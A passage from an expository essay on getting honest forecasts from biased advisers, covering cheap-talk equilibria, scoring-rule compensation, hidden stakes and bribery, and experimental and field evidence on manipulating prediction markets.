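If the company believed every figure she gave, she would add $100,000 to the true one. If it subtracted $100,000 to allow for this, she would add $200,000. She therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, but she may be able to report a vague one.

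Suppose she says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the best budget is below or above some cut-off c. The company then sets the budget in the middle of the range she has indicated, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". She will stick to the cut-off only if she is indifferent between the two words when the best budget is exactly c. At that point she wants c + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two budgets:

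c + 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2.

This gives c = 0.3. The company spends $150,000 after "low" and $650,000 after "high". If the best figure is $290,000, the manager would like $390,000, which is slightly closer to $150,000 than to $650,000. So she honestly says "low". She would have liked to ask for a little more, but her only other option is "high", which would give her far more than she wants.

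A range of width w adds w³/12 to the company's expected squared error, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, the company would always spend $500,000, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

By the same calculation, a bias of b gives a cut-off of ½ − 2b, which falls to zero when b reaches 0.25. A manager with that bias wants $250,000 even when the best budget is nothing. With a larger bias, she would say "high" whatever she knew, and the company would learn nothing. A smaller bias lets her distinguish more ranges, each wider than the one below it by 4b.

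| Manager's bias | Most ranges she can distinguish | Company's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | 0.003 |
| $50,000 | 3 | 0.016 |
| $100,000 | 2 | 0.031 |
| $200,000 | 2 | 0.061 |
| $250,000 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. Whatever her bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the company ignores her and she has no reason to say anything useful.

This hurts the manager too. Her expected loss is 0.041 with the two messages, but would be 0.01 if she could commit to telling the exact truth.

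The company might do better to stop asking and let her set the budget. She would overspend by $100,000 every time, giving a squared error of 0.01, about a third of the error with advice. In 2002, the economist Wouter Dessein made the general case for handing over decisions like this. Here, a spending cap of $900,000 would reduce the error slightly further, to just under 0.009. But if her bias were above about $289,000, letting her decide would be worse than ignoring her.

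The company could also ask for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the manager has sales data that she can hide but not forge. If the data justified the full $1 million, she would show them. Silence would then suggest a lower figure, so a manager whose data justified $900,000 would also show them, and so on down the scale. Only a manager with the worst possible data would have nothing to gain by showing them. This reasoning works only if the company is sure that she has the data.

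### A second adviser

The company could also ask a brand manager who, like the marketing manager, knows the best figure and wants $100,000 more. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied advisers who speak in turn and found that consulting two who are biased in the same direction never helps. If the marketing manager exaggerates, the brand manager is happy to go along.

The company could instead have each of them write down a figure in private and use the lower one. If one of them is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the company will ignore her higher figure. She doesn't want to understate either, since that would shrink the budget. But they could easily defeat this rule by agreeing to add $100,000 each. And if they are honest but sometimes mistaken, the lower figure will be too low on average.

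A finance director who wants to spend $100,000 less than the best figure is more useful. The company first asks the marketing manager whether the best budget is above $200,000. If she says no, it spends $100,000. If she says yes, it asks the finance director whether the best budget is above $800,000, and spends $900,000 if he says yes and $500,000 if he says no. Both do best by answering honestly. When the best figure is $200,000, for example, the manager wants $300,000, which is equally far from the $100,000 she gets by saying no and the $500,000 she gets by saying yes. The expected squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.019. Krishna and Morgan found that opposing advisers are better than a single one, and that the company may even learn the exact best figure if it lets them respond to each other.

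The company can learn more from its advisers when it has several decisions to make. Suppose it must set both an advertising budget and a research budget. The marketing manager wants too much advertising and the head of research wants too much research, but each agrees with the company about the other's budget, so the company can ask each of them about that one. An adviser who wants both budgets to be $100,000 too high can also be useful, because she has no reason to lie about how far apart they should be.

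Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two advisers can reveal everything in this way, however large their biases, as long as those biases point in different directions. But in his model both advisers know everything. A real marketing manager probably knows little about research, the subject on which the company can trust her. The method also fails if the total budget is fixed, because every dollar for research then comes out of advertising, which gives her a stake in both questions.

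### More honesty than the theory allows

In 2006 Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang published a laboratory test of the game with one adviser. The adviser saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a partner, who then chose an action. The partner earned most by matching the number, while the adviser earned most if the action exceeded the number by a set amount.

Advisers with larger biases passed on less information, as the theory predicts. But advisers revealed more than they would have in even the most informative equilibrium, and their partners trusted them more than the theory predicts. They conveyed some information even when their bias was so large that the theory predicts none. Cai and Wang called this overcommunication and suggested that it occurs because people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Some advisers tell the truth, and others exaggerate only enough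 to fool a partner who believes them.

The company can therefore probably learn more from its manager than the table above implies. But it shouldn't count on this, because she has been through many budget rounds and has far more at stake than a participant in an experiment. People also find it hard to exploit more elaborate arrangements. When Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson tested one with two advisers and two issues in 2016, usually only part of the truth came out, though all of it did in some settings.

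### Paying her for what honesty costs

If the company can check a forecast later, it can pay the manager in a way that rewards honesty. Suppose the company is deciding whether to fund an advertising campaign that will make $1 million if the market for its product grows next year and lose $1 million if it doesn't. The company will fund the campaign if the manager puts the chance of growth above 50%. The campaign doesn't affect whether the market grows.

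Boutilier describes a division head who gains influence if her company approves a project but loses power if the product then fails. Suppose likewise that a successful campaign is worth $12,000 to the marketing manager, while a failed one costs her $4,000. She then wants the campaign whenever the chance of growth is above 25%.

She believes the chance is 40%. If she says so, the company will drop a campaign that is worth 0.4 × $12,000 − 0.6 × $4,000 = $2,400 to her on average. Boutilier's simplest compensation rule repays her for this loss. The company works out which decision she would have preferred if her forecast is right, and pays her the difference between what that decision would have brought her and what she actually gets.

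| Her forecast | Company's decision | Payment if the market grows | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | No campaign | $0 | $0 |
| 25% to 50% | No campaign | $12,000 | She owes $4,000 |
| Above 50% | Campaign | $0 | $0 |

She expects $2,400 from the payment if she honestly says 40%, and the same amount from the campaign if she says 60%. Lying leaves her no better or worse off, so the company should add an ordinary reward for accuracy. At $10,000 per unit of Brier score, even the smallest lie that would get the campaign funded costs her about $100.

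Boutilier proved that a formula can make honesty the manager's best strategy only if, like the mayor's, it subtracts her stake in the chosen action from a proper score. These formulas differ in how much the score pays. If the company paid only the accuracy reward and deducted the value of the campaign, a manager who forecast an 80% chance of growth would have to give up $8,800 on average, and she might prefer to say nothing. She might also say nothing if she thought the company would fund the campaign without her forecast. The rule in the table is the cheapest one under which she never does better by staying silent, whatever she thinks the company would do.

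The company doesn't have to tell her its threshold. It can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever its eventual decision is worth to her, as long as she can verify what it decided.

The company does have to know roughly what the campaign is worth to her, just as the mayor had to know about the kickback. Suppose it knows this well enough to cap her gain from lying at $400. At $10,000 per unit, a lie of 20 percentage points costs her only $400 in expected score. She could therefore believe that the chance of growth is just over 30%, report 50%, and lead the company into a campaign with an expected loss of almost $400,000. To limit her lies to two points, the company would have to pay $1 million per unit.

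Boutilier suggests a cheaper way to limit the damage. A lie matters only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, so the company can use a score that penalizes errors heavily around 50% and lightly elsewhere. If the company has several thresholds, the penalty should be heaviest around those where a wrong decision would cost it most.

Boutilier thinks compensation is most practical when the adviser's interests mostly match the company's, as with many employees, or when her stake is small compared with the company's, as with many outside consultants. Compensation is harder in a market because the manager's forecast might lead the company to drop the campaign, but the next trader's might lead it to fund the campaign, so she can't be sure which decision her payment should make up for. Boutilier sketches a market that deals with this, but the sponsor may have to pay every trader more than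 it would pay a single expert.

### When nobody knows who has a stake

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, examines what a decision maker can do when advisers hide their stakes in the decision. Their example is a city that asks climate scientists for the chance of an extreme storm and uses the answers to decide how much to spend on flood defences. One scientist may have ties to a construction company, while another may own property that a flood barrier would make less valuable.

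They proved that no payment scheme with a limited budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew what its advisers really believed. The only exception is a city that ignores its advisers. This is consistent with Boutilier's rule, which relies on the company knowing the stakes.

Suppose the city spends $100 million times the average forecast of 20 scientists. It has $5 million to pay for accuracy, so each scientist's Brier score is worth $250,000 per unit. One of them secretly earns a cent for every dollar the city spends. If she raises her forecast by d above what she believes, the city spends an extra $5 million × d, and she earns an extra $50,000 × d. Her expected penalty for the exaggeration is $250,000 × d². Her best choice is d = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This earns her $5,000, costs her an expected $2,500 and raises the city's spending by $500,000.

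If she earned only a tenth of a cent per dollar, she would exaggerate by one point. She would never be completely honest, because the penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the lie gets smaller.

The city can reduce the distortion by raising its budget or by consulting more scientists for the same total pay. If 40 scientists shared the $5 million, she would still exaggerate by 10 points, but her forecast would count for half as much and raise spending by only $250,000. Adding scientists helps only if the new ones have no stake in the decision. If every scientist had the same secret stake, the city would overspend by $10 million whether it consulted 20 or 40.

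Making spending less responsive to the forecasts helps even more, because the distortion grows with the square of that responsiveness. If the city spent $50 million times the average forecast instead of $100 million, a scientist with the same stake would distort its spending by a quarter as much.

A trigger is the worst kind of response to a forecast, because spending jumps all at once. Wüthrich and colleagues proved that when a decision rule has a jump, secret stakes can move the decision by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however small the stakes and however large the budget. For a city choosing between spending nothing and spending $100 million, that is at least $6.25 million.

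They designed a payment rule for decisions that change gradually with the forecast, and for at least one family of these decisions it does nearly as well as any rule could. Like Boutilier's score, it concentrates the penalties where a change in the forecast has the most effect. If the city would spend one fixed amount for any forecast below 40% and a larger fixed amount for any above 60%, it would put more of its budget into rewarding accuracy between those two figures.

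### Making bribes too expensive

Manipulation is easier to prevent if the scientists have no stake of their own and an outsider has to bribe them. In an example from Wüthrich and colleagues, a city plans to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the average forecast. A construction company makes a 5% profit on whatever the city spends, and offers scientists a share of the spending. Under the researchers' payment rule, a total budget of $100 million is enough to prevent bribery if the city consults one scientist. The city needs $5 million with 20 scientists and $1 million with 100.

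Bribery becomes unprofitable because the company has to pay the scientist a share of all the spending, including the $30 million that the city would have spent anyway. Suppose the company promises one of 20 scientists a cent per dollar of spending, and the city pays for accuracy at the same rate as before. She raises spending by $500,000, which brings the company $25,000 in profit, but the bribe costs at least $300,000.

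A company that knew roughly what the city would spend without bribery could avoid this by offering the scientist a share of only the increase. At a cent per dollar, the bribe would then cost the company $5,000 and bring in $25,000. The theorem covers only bribes proportional to total spending, so it is little reassurance to a city if contractors can make more selective offers.

### Traders whose interests everyone knows

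A market might still forecast well when one trader stands to profit from a particular price, if the other traders know about her interest. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues consider a health agency that runs a market on whether flu will be widespread and uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker trades first, and everyone knows it profits from a high final price. An independent trader goes last, using his own information and what he can infer from the maker's trade.

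In one of their examples, the maker has seen signs of either a bad flu season or a mild one. Its honest forecast would be 64% after bad signs and 54% after mild ones. The final price will be 10 points higher if the independent trader believes the maker saw bad signs. Suppose the market pays $1,000 per unit of a logarithmic score and each point is worth $10 to the maker, which makes that belief worth $100.

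If the independent trader took every forecast at face value, the maker would always forecast 64%, which would lower its expected score by only $21 after mild signs. The trader knows this, so he can't take a 64% forecast at face value. But the maker can convince him by forecasting more than 64%.

| Maker's forecast | Expected cost after bad signs | Expected cost after mild signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | $0 | $21 |
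| 74.7% | $28 | $100 |
| 82.7% | $100 | $220 |

A maker that had seen only mild signs would lose as much by forecasting 74.7% as it could gain by being believed. The trader can therefore safely conclude that a maker forecasting 74.7% has seen bad signs. The maker pays $28 to gain $100. The trader then corrects the exaggeration, and the final price is as accurate as if both had been honest. Only someone who acted on the price before the trader corrected it would be misled.

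The idea resembles Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take degrees that teach them nothing useful, because less able workers would find the same degrees not worth the effort. Here the maker wastes $28 to prove something it could have stated for free if anyone could have trusted its word.

Any forecast from 74.7% to 82.7% could play the same role. In other equilibria, the maker sometimes or always makes the same forecast whatever it has seen, so some of its information never reaches the price. Chen and colleagues argue that 74.7% is the most natural outcome, because a maker that had seen mild signs could never gain by going above it. Traders in a real market would need to know the size of the maker's stake quite accurately to work this out.

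Sometimes no forecast is convincing. This can happen if the maker gains more from being believed after mild signs than after bad ones, because it would then be willing to exaggerate further when its claim was false than when it was true. Chen and colleagues showed that this problem does not arise under the logarithmic rule when the maker's information is independent of the other trader's.

The damage is greater when the maker's interest is secret. Suppose the independent trader thinks the maker may have no interest in the price. A maker with no interest would honestly report 64% after bad signs, so a maker with a hidden interest could report 64% after mild signs, at a cost of $21, and pass for an honest one. Chen and colleagues proved that some information is always lost in such cases, however small the chance of a hidden interest. If that chance is tiny, the loss is tiny too. But the honest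 maker bears part of it, because the trader gives less weight to a warning of a bad season that might have come from someone with vaccine to sell.

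## The Policy Analysis Market and tests of whether informed traders defeat manipulators

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on matters such as political stability and military activity in the Middle East. Officials could have read the prices alongside their intelligence reports. On 28 July two US senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the market as a "terror market" and called for an immediate halt. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

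Many critics found it repugnant that people might profit from violence. Others feared that a terrorist might bet on an attack and then carry it out (outcome manipulation), or bet on an attack somewhere else to distract officials from his real target (price manipulation). The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulating a market with few participants could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when terrorists would strike. But Stiglitz's worry applies to any market that officials act on, because a hostile government might be willing to lose money to make a rival look unstable.

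Robin Hanson, who had helped design the market, disagreed with the critics. In *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), he and the economist Ryan Oprea argued that people who try to distort prices can end up making them more accurate. They later published the argument under a more cautious title, *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009).

### How a manipulator can improve a forecast

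In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has a target price, and his dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between that target and the actual price. He also cares about his trading profits, so he pushes the price only part of the way. Other traders are uncertain about his target, although they may have a good idea of whether he wants to raise or lower the price.

The blogger Matt Yglesias objected that polluters could afford to lose money in a market on climate change if this helped to defeat clean-energy laws. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. To illustrate their disagreement, suppose a contract pays more the more the climate warms, and a coal company wants the contract's price to be low.

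The model is a type devised by the economist Albert Kyle. In a simple version, dealers see only the total of all orders, not who placed them, and set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value given that total. If purchases exceed what they expected, they raise the price, because some of the buyers may know that the contract is worth more.

Dealers know roughly what the coal company wants and expect it to sell 2,000 contracts. If it does, they learn nothing and do not change the price. If it sold none, they would suspect that someone with private information had bought 2,000 to offset the company's sales, and would raise the price. The company therefore has to sell 2,000 contracts to keep the price where it would have been if the company were not in the market. This is why the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices in Hanson and Oprea's model.

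The company can still move the price by selling more or less than dealers expect. How much it sells depends on private matters, such as how worried it is about the next bill, and reveals nothing about the climate. These surprises have the same effect as bets by people who trade for fun. They make informed traders harder to detect, because dealers react less to each order when more orders carry no information.

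Suppose dealers' initial estimate of the contract's value is typically wrong by 10 cents, and meaningless orders typically come to 1,000 contracts in one direction or the other. ("Typically" here means the standard deviation.) If N traders know the true value, each expects to earn

$0.10 × 1,000 / [(N + 1)√N]

before paying for research, and the typical error left in the price is 10/√(N + 1) cents. If the research costs $20, two people will do it. They earn about $24 each, whereas three would earn only $14 each. The price is then typically wrong by 5.8 cents.

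When the coal company starts trading, the unpredictable part of its trading raises meaningless orders to 3,000 contracts. The two informed traders respond by trading three times as much as before, so the price stays exactly as accurate. But they now earn $71 each, which attracts others to do the research. Five informed traders earn $22 each and six would earn only $17.50, so the number settles at five. The typical error falls to 4.1 cents, and the five traders earn $112 in total, mostly from the coal company.

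### What the argument requires

Changing the assumptions in this example shows how much the result depends on them.

| Situation | Informed traders | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers' estimate before any trading | None | 10.0 cents |
| No manipulator | 2 | 5.8 cents |
| Manipulator, and others can do research | 5 | 4.1 cents |
| Manipulator, but nobody else can get the information | 2 | 5.8 cents |
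| Same, and informed traders can't afford bigger bets | 2 | 9.0 cents |
| Manipulator whom nobody expects sells 2,000 contracts | 2 | 11.1 cents |

Accuracy improves only if more people can find out the truth. Traders in a climate market might be able to do this by hiring a scientist, but it would be much harder to find out what a foreign general intends to do next week.

Informed traders also need enough money to match the manipulator's bets, or his trades will outweigh theirs. Hanson and Oprea assumed that traders don't mind risk, but many people would hesitate to triple a bet against an opponent who might know more than they do.

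Manipulation does the most harm when nobody expects it. Dealers mistake the manipulator's 2,000 sales for bad news and lower the price by more than 9 cents, and an official would then do better to ignore the market. The same thing happens if traders know about the manipulator but misjudge which way he wants to move the price. For example, they might assume that a government wants to look stable when it actually wants to look fragile to attract foreign aid.

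In Chen and colleagues' example, a vaccine maker's hidden interest in the price always destroyed some information. This seems to contradict Hanson and Oprea, but unlike in their model, the other trader couldn't acquire more information to make up for the loss.

Even where accuracy improves, it does so only on average. With five informed traders in the coal example, the company still lowers the price by 3.7 cents if it sells 3,000 more contracts than dealers expect. Hanson accepts that a particular trade moves the price, but says that prices are more accurate over many occasions because everybody knows such trades are possible. This is less reassuring for an organisation with a trigger than for someone who consults many prices, because the company needs to succeed only on the day when the price is 3 cents from the threshold.

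An Overcoming Bias reader asked how an honest insider could move the price if a manipulator can't. Dealers in this kind of model can't tell the two apart, so they move the price part of the way for both. Hanson describes the theory as a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee, and says laboratory experiments have confirmed it.

### Experiments in which manipulators failed

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published one of these experiments in 2006. Traders dealt in an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other. If the possible payments were $0, $40 and $100 and the actual payment was $40, for example, half would know it wasn't $0 and half would know it wasn't $100. Together, the traders had enough information to work out the payment.

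In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. They tried to push the price up, but it remained as accurate as before. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports Hanson and his co-authors' explanation that everyone knew the manipulators wanted a high price, so the other traders allowed for it. This matches the part of the model in which dealers already expect the coal company to sell.

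*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added observers who watched the market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two times in three. Some traders also received a target value, chosen without regard to the truth, and earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed it. These traders tried to manipulate the price, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

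The manipulators in both experiments had a weak incentive to distort the price. Each bore their own trading losses but shared the benefit with the others, so each would have preferred to let the others take the losses. A single oil company or foreign government would not have this free-rider problem.

### Manipulators with money and nothing to lose

In an experiment published in 2013, Deck and colleagues set up conditions that strongly favored manipulators. Eight traders at Chapman University in California bet on whether an outcome would be black or white. A contract paid 100 units for black and nothing for white. As before, each trader had a clue that was right two times in three. Opposing clues cancel out, and each extra clue on one side doubles the odds of that outcome. So if five clues pointed to black and three to white, the odds of black were 4 to 1 and the correct price was 80.

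Other participants, the forecasters, watched the trading, divided 100 units between black and white, and were paid according to a proper scoring rule. In 16 of the 20 periods, one manipulator joined the market. He knew the true colour and had four times as much money as an ordinary trader, which gave him a third of all the money in the market. His pay depended only on how many units the forecasters put on the wrong colour. He earned $6.25 for the period if they split their units evenly and $12.50 if they put them all on the wrong colour. Everyone else knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods.

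Deck and colleagues compared prices and forecasts with the best estimate possible from all eight clues. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Correlation with the best estimate | No manipulators | No manipulators, traders have more money | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Forecasts | 0.45 | 0.64 | Between −0.37 and 0.08, depending on the forecasters' experience |

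The manipulators made the prices useless. The middle column shows that the extra money in the market did not cause this. Forecasters with no experience of the experiment did worse than chance, and their forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the true colour.

The experiment is strong evidence that manipulation can work, but not of how often it would. Only one group of eight traders took part in each version, so some of the difference between versions could be due to who was in each group. The researchers also chose the manipulators from the more successful traders in earlier sessions.

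The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods they took part in, even though they had no reason to try to make money. The ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. Deck and colleagues find this worrying because people usually assume that trading losses will discourage manipulators. But these manipulators knew the true colour, which made it easy to profit on some of their trades. A terrorist who knows his own plans has the same advantage, but a coal company doesn't, because it doesn't know the future climate.

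Uninformed manipulators may sometimes profit too. In 2010 Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz added a computer program to an experimental market. The program had no information about the asset's value, and always bought early and sold late. It raised average prices when the asset had a low value and some traders knew this, though it had no significant effect on the last price of the session. It also made money, while the human traders lost money.

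Deck and colleagues suggest that decision makers can protect themselves from manipulation by watching the offers traders post as well as trade prices. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but posted only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The highest-earning forecasters took into account whether offers to buy outnumbered offers to sell.

Inferring the answer from the balance of offers would be hard in practice. Without manipulators, offers to buy outnumbered offers to sell by about two when the answer was black, and offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy by about two when it was white. With manipulators, offers to sell were more numerous in both cases, by about two for black and four for white. A forecaster would have to know how much manipulators had shifted the balance to interpret it. And once manipulators learned that decision makers were watching the offers, they could post misleading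 ones, a possibility that Deck and colleagues leave for later research.

### Managers who stop trusting the price

Some of the experienced forecasters in Deck and colleagues' experiment had learned not to trust prices. Those who had been forecasters in an earlier session without manipulators tended to move their money away from black when its price rose, but their forecasts were still unrelated to the truth. Distrust can do harm when prices are reliable, and Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) measured that harm in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*.

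Their experiment, at the University of Exeter, had groups of eight traders and four managers. One of three technologies, solar, wind or gas, was the best. If it was wind, four traders learned that it wasn't solar, and the other four learned that it wasn't gas. They traded three contracts, each of which paid 10 units if its technology was best. The managers saw the trading prices and then voted for one of the technologies or for the status quo. Each manager earned 400 units if the group chose the right technology, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo.

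When nobody manipulates, all eight traders think wind has an even chance of being best, while only four think solar might be best and only four think gas might be. Demand for wind contracts is therefore highest, and the prices show that wind is best.

In some periods, two of the traders who know that solar is wrong earn 1,000 units if the managers choose it, and lose 400 if the managers make any other change. These two can buy solar contracts as if they thought solar was right. The four traders who can rule out only gas then see strong demand for both solar and wind, and can't tell which is right. Choo and colleagues' model predicts that manipulators can hide the right option this way, but can't push the wrong option's price above it.

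In half the sessions, everyone knew whether the current period included manipulators. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did.

| | Highest price pointed to the right option | Managers chose the right option | Average payoff available from following prices | Average payoff from managers' own votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knows | 93% | 93% | 343 | 312 |
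| No manipulators, but people suspect them | 95% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows | 75% | 59% | 180 to 230 | Below 100 |
| Manipulators, and people suspect them | 68% | 43% | 130 to 175 | Below 100 |

(The ranges depend on how clear a lead the highest price must have before a manager follows it.)

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as good a guide as when everyone knew the market was free of manipulation, but managers ignored them or voted against them about a quarter of the time and gave up 37% of their potential earnings. With seven groups in each half of the experiment, the fall in votes for the right option just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

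When there actually were manipulators, the managers earned even less than the 100 they would have earned by always leaving things as they were. They could have done better by following prices, although these were less reliable. When they knew about the manipulators, 30% of their votes went to an option other than the one with the highest price. It would have helped them to check whether the highest price was at least four times the next highest. When it was, the option with the highest price was the right one in 25 of 28 manipulated markets.

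The managers had some reason to be cautious. In five of the 14 groups, they would have earned more in manipulated periods by leaving things alone than by following prices. Choo and colleagues found signs that managers could tell which markets to trust, since managers followed prices most often in the four groups where prices were always right, but four groups are too few to be sure.

These results could support using a trigger, since a rule that always adopted the option with the highest price would have beaten the managers in every row of the table. But the manipulators in this experiment had to overcome sceptical managers as well as the other traders. If they had known that the option with the highest price would be adopted automatically, they might have spent more on raising the price of the false option.

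Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade, and telling decision makers about the restriction so that they trust the prices more. They also propose testing whether it helps to have traders declare their interests or to show managers how accurate similar markets have been. People may be reluctant to trust markets for other reasons. In a 2020 study by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, markets performed better than group discussions when some members had a reason to mislead, yet participants said they trusted the discussions more.

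### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ most in what manipulators stood to gain compared with what they could lose.

| Experiment | Manipulators' pay | Manipulators' resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Trading profits and a bonus for a high price | Ordinary traders | Prices as accurate as before |
| Oprea, Porter and colleagues | Trading profits and a bonus for misled observers | Ordinary traders | Observers as accurate as before |
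| Deck and colleagues | Only the forecasters' mistakes | One trader with a third of the money | Prices lost their value as forecasts |
| Choo and colleagues | Trading profits and a large stake in the decision | Two ordinary traders out of eight | Highest price right 68% to 75% of the time, instead of 93% to 95% |

Deck and colleagues removed the cost of manipulation, while Choo and colleagues kept it small relative to the gain. Each trader began with cash and contracts worth 250 units, and a manipulator was 1,400 units better off if the managers chose her option instead of the right one. This shows that manipulators don't need unusual wealth if they stand to gain enough from the decision.

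The other traders' knowledge of the manipulators' aims also mattered. In the 2006 experiment, they knew that manipulators wanted a high price. In the study by Choo and colleagues, they didn't know which option the manipulators favoured, and in the study by Deck and colleagues, they didn't know whether the manipulator wanted forecasters to choose black or white.

Manipulators can do little visible damage to a market that is already inaccurate. Choo and colleagues say that earlier single-asset experiments failed to combine traders' information fully even without manipulation, and they designed their own experiment so that its market would. Deck and colleagues view the 2006 market more favourably, saying that it identified the payment. If Choo and colleagues are right, the earlier markets may have seemed robust to manipulation partly because they had little accuracy to lose.

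None of the four experiments tested the most surprising part of Hanson and Oprea's theory, that manipulators improve prices by making it worthwhile for other people to do research. The researchers gave traders their clues for free, and nobody could buy more. The experiments in which manipulators failed are therefore consistent with the theory, but they don't show that manipulators attract better-informed opponents. Nor is the theory refuted by the experiments in which manipulators succeeded, because in a real market the ordinary traders' losses might have led someone to investigate.

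Traders in the urn experiment by Teschner and colleagues had no stake in which urn the computer chose, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter. The group notes that two of its members, Gimpel and Teschner, also found manipulation in conditional markets they ran in 2013, where traders did have such a stake.

### Elections and racetracks

Manipulators in real markets seldom reveal themselves, but a few cases are known. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a political party urged its supporters to buy its contracts in an election market, and prices rose briefly. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied a century of attempts to manipulate American election markets. They found that nearly all of the attempts moved prices at first, but prices soon returned close to their old level.

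Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets of their own on the 2000 presidential election. In an earlier test, the economist Colin Camerer made large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Gamblers see thousands of races and may largely agree on what the odds should be, so they can recognise a mistake more easily than traders betting on a war or a new law.

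The largest known case is from 2012, when a single trader on the Intrade exchange placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the presidential campaign. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi estimated from the exchange's records that the trader lost almost $4 million. Over the same period, Intrade's prices implied a lower chance of Barack Obama winning than those on the rival exchange Betfair. The trader may have been trying to encourage Romney's donors and voters by making his chances look better than they were. But the records don't rule out that the trader sincerely expected Romney to win.

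If this was manipulation, the $4 million it cost was a small sum for a presidential campaign. Other traders took the opposite side and eventually collected the money, as Hanson's theory predicts, but the gap between the two exchanges lasted for days, which would have been long enough to trigger a decision based on the price.

Observers faced the same puzzle in 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million in mysterious bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket. Trump won, so an official who had dismissed the price as manipulated would have ignored a move in the right direction.

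### Random trades in 817 markets

In historical cases, if a price rises after a large bet and later falls, nobody knows where it would have been without the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem by choosing their bets at random. They used Manifold, a website where users create markets on politics, technology, sport and other topics, and trade in a currency that they could donate to charity but not convert back into cash. In each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi either raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or did nothing.

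Immediately afterwards, the markets they had pushed up were about 10 points above the ones they had pushed down. This gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the original effect lasted two months.

Some markets corrected themselves much faster than others.

| Type of market | Share of the push that traders undid in a week |
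|---|---|
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 19% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% |
| Question not on the forecasting site Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

The comparison with Metaculus suggests that traders resist a false price better when they have another forecast to check it against, though the difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so they can't be sure any one characteristic caused the faster correction. But an organisation that relies on a market could cheaply publish a separate forecast, such as a survey of experts, next to the price.

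Their model explains why correction might stop early. In the simplest simulation, 11 traders have beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each has limited money and dislikes risk. The price starts at 50%. When an outsider pushes it up to 55%, the traders sell, but the price falls only 40% of the way back. No trader is both convinced that 50% is the right price and willing to bet everything on it. The original price was just the point where the optimists' and pessimists' bets balanced, and the outsider's money has shifted that point. If traders adopt the market price as their own belief, the price doesn't fall back at all.

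These manipulations were very cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided any market in which a 5-point push would have cost more than $2. Near a price of 50%, someone who spotted a $2 push and fully reversed it could have expected to earn about 10 cents, so it is not surprising that many people didn't try. The markets were also small, with 27 traders on average at the time of the push.

A second experiment used 110 Manifold markets in which traders could exchange their winnings for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72 per market to move prices by 4 points. Traders seemed to correct these prices faster, but the difference disappeared among markets with recent trading. Even so, real money did not prevent manipulation, at least at this scale, because the prices Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up were still higher than the ones they had pushed down on each of the six days with full data.

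The persistence of these effects is a problem for Hanson's advice to measure prices over a short, known period just before a decision. That protects against a last-minute push, but does little against someone who pushed the price a month earlier, when nobody was paying much attention, if two-thirds of the effect remains.

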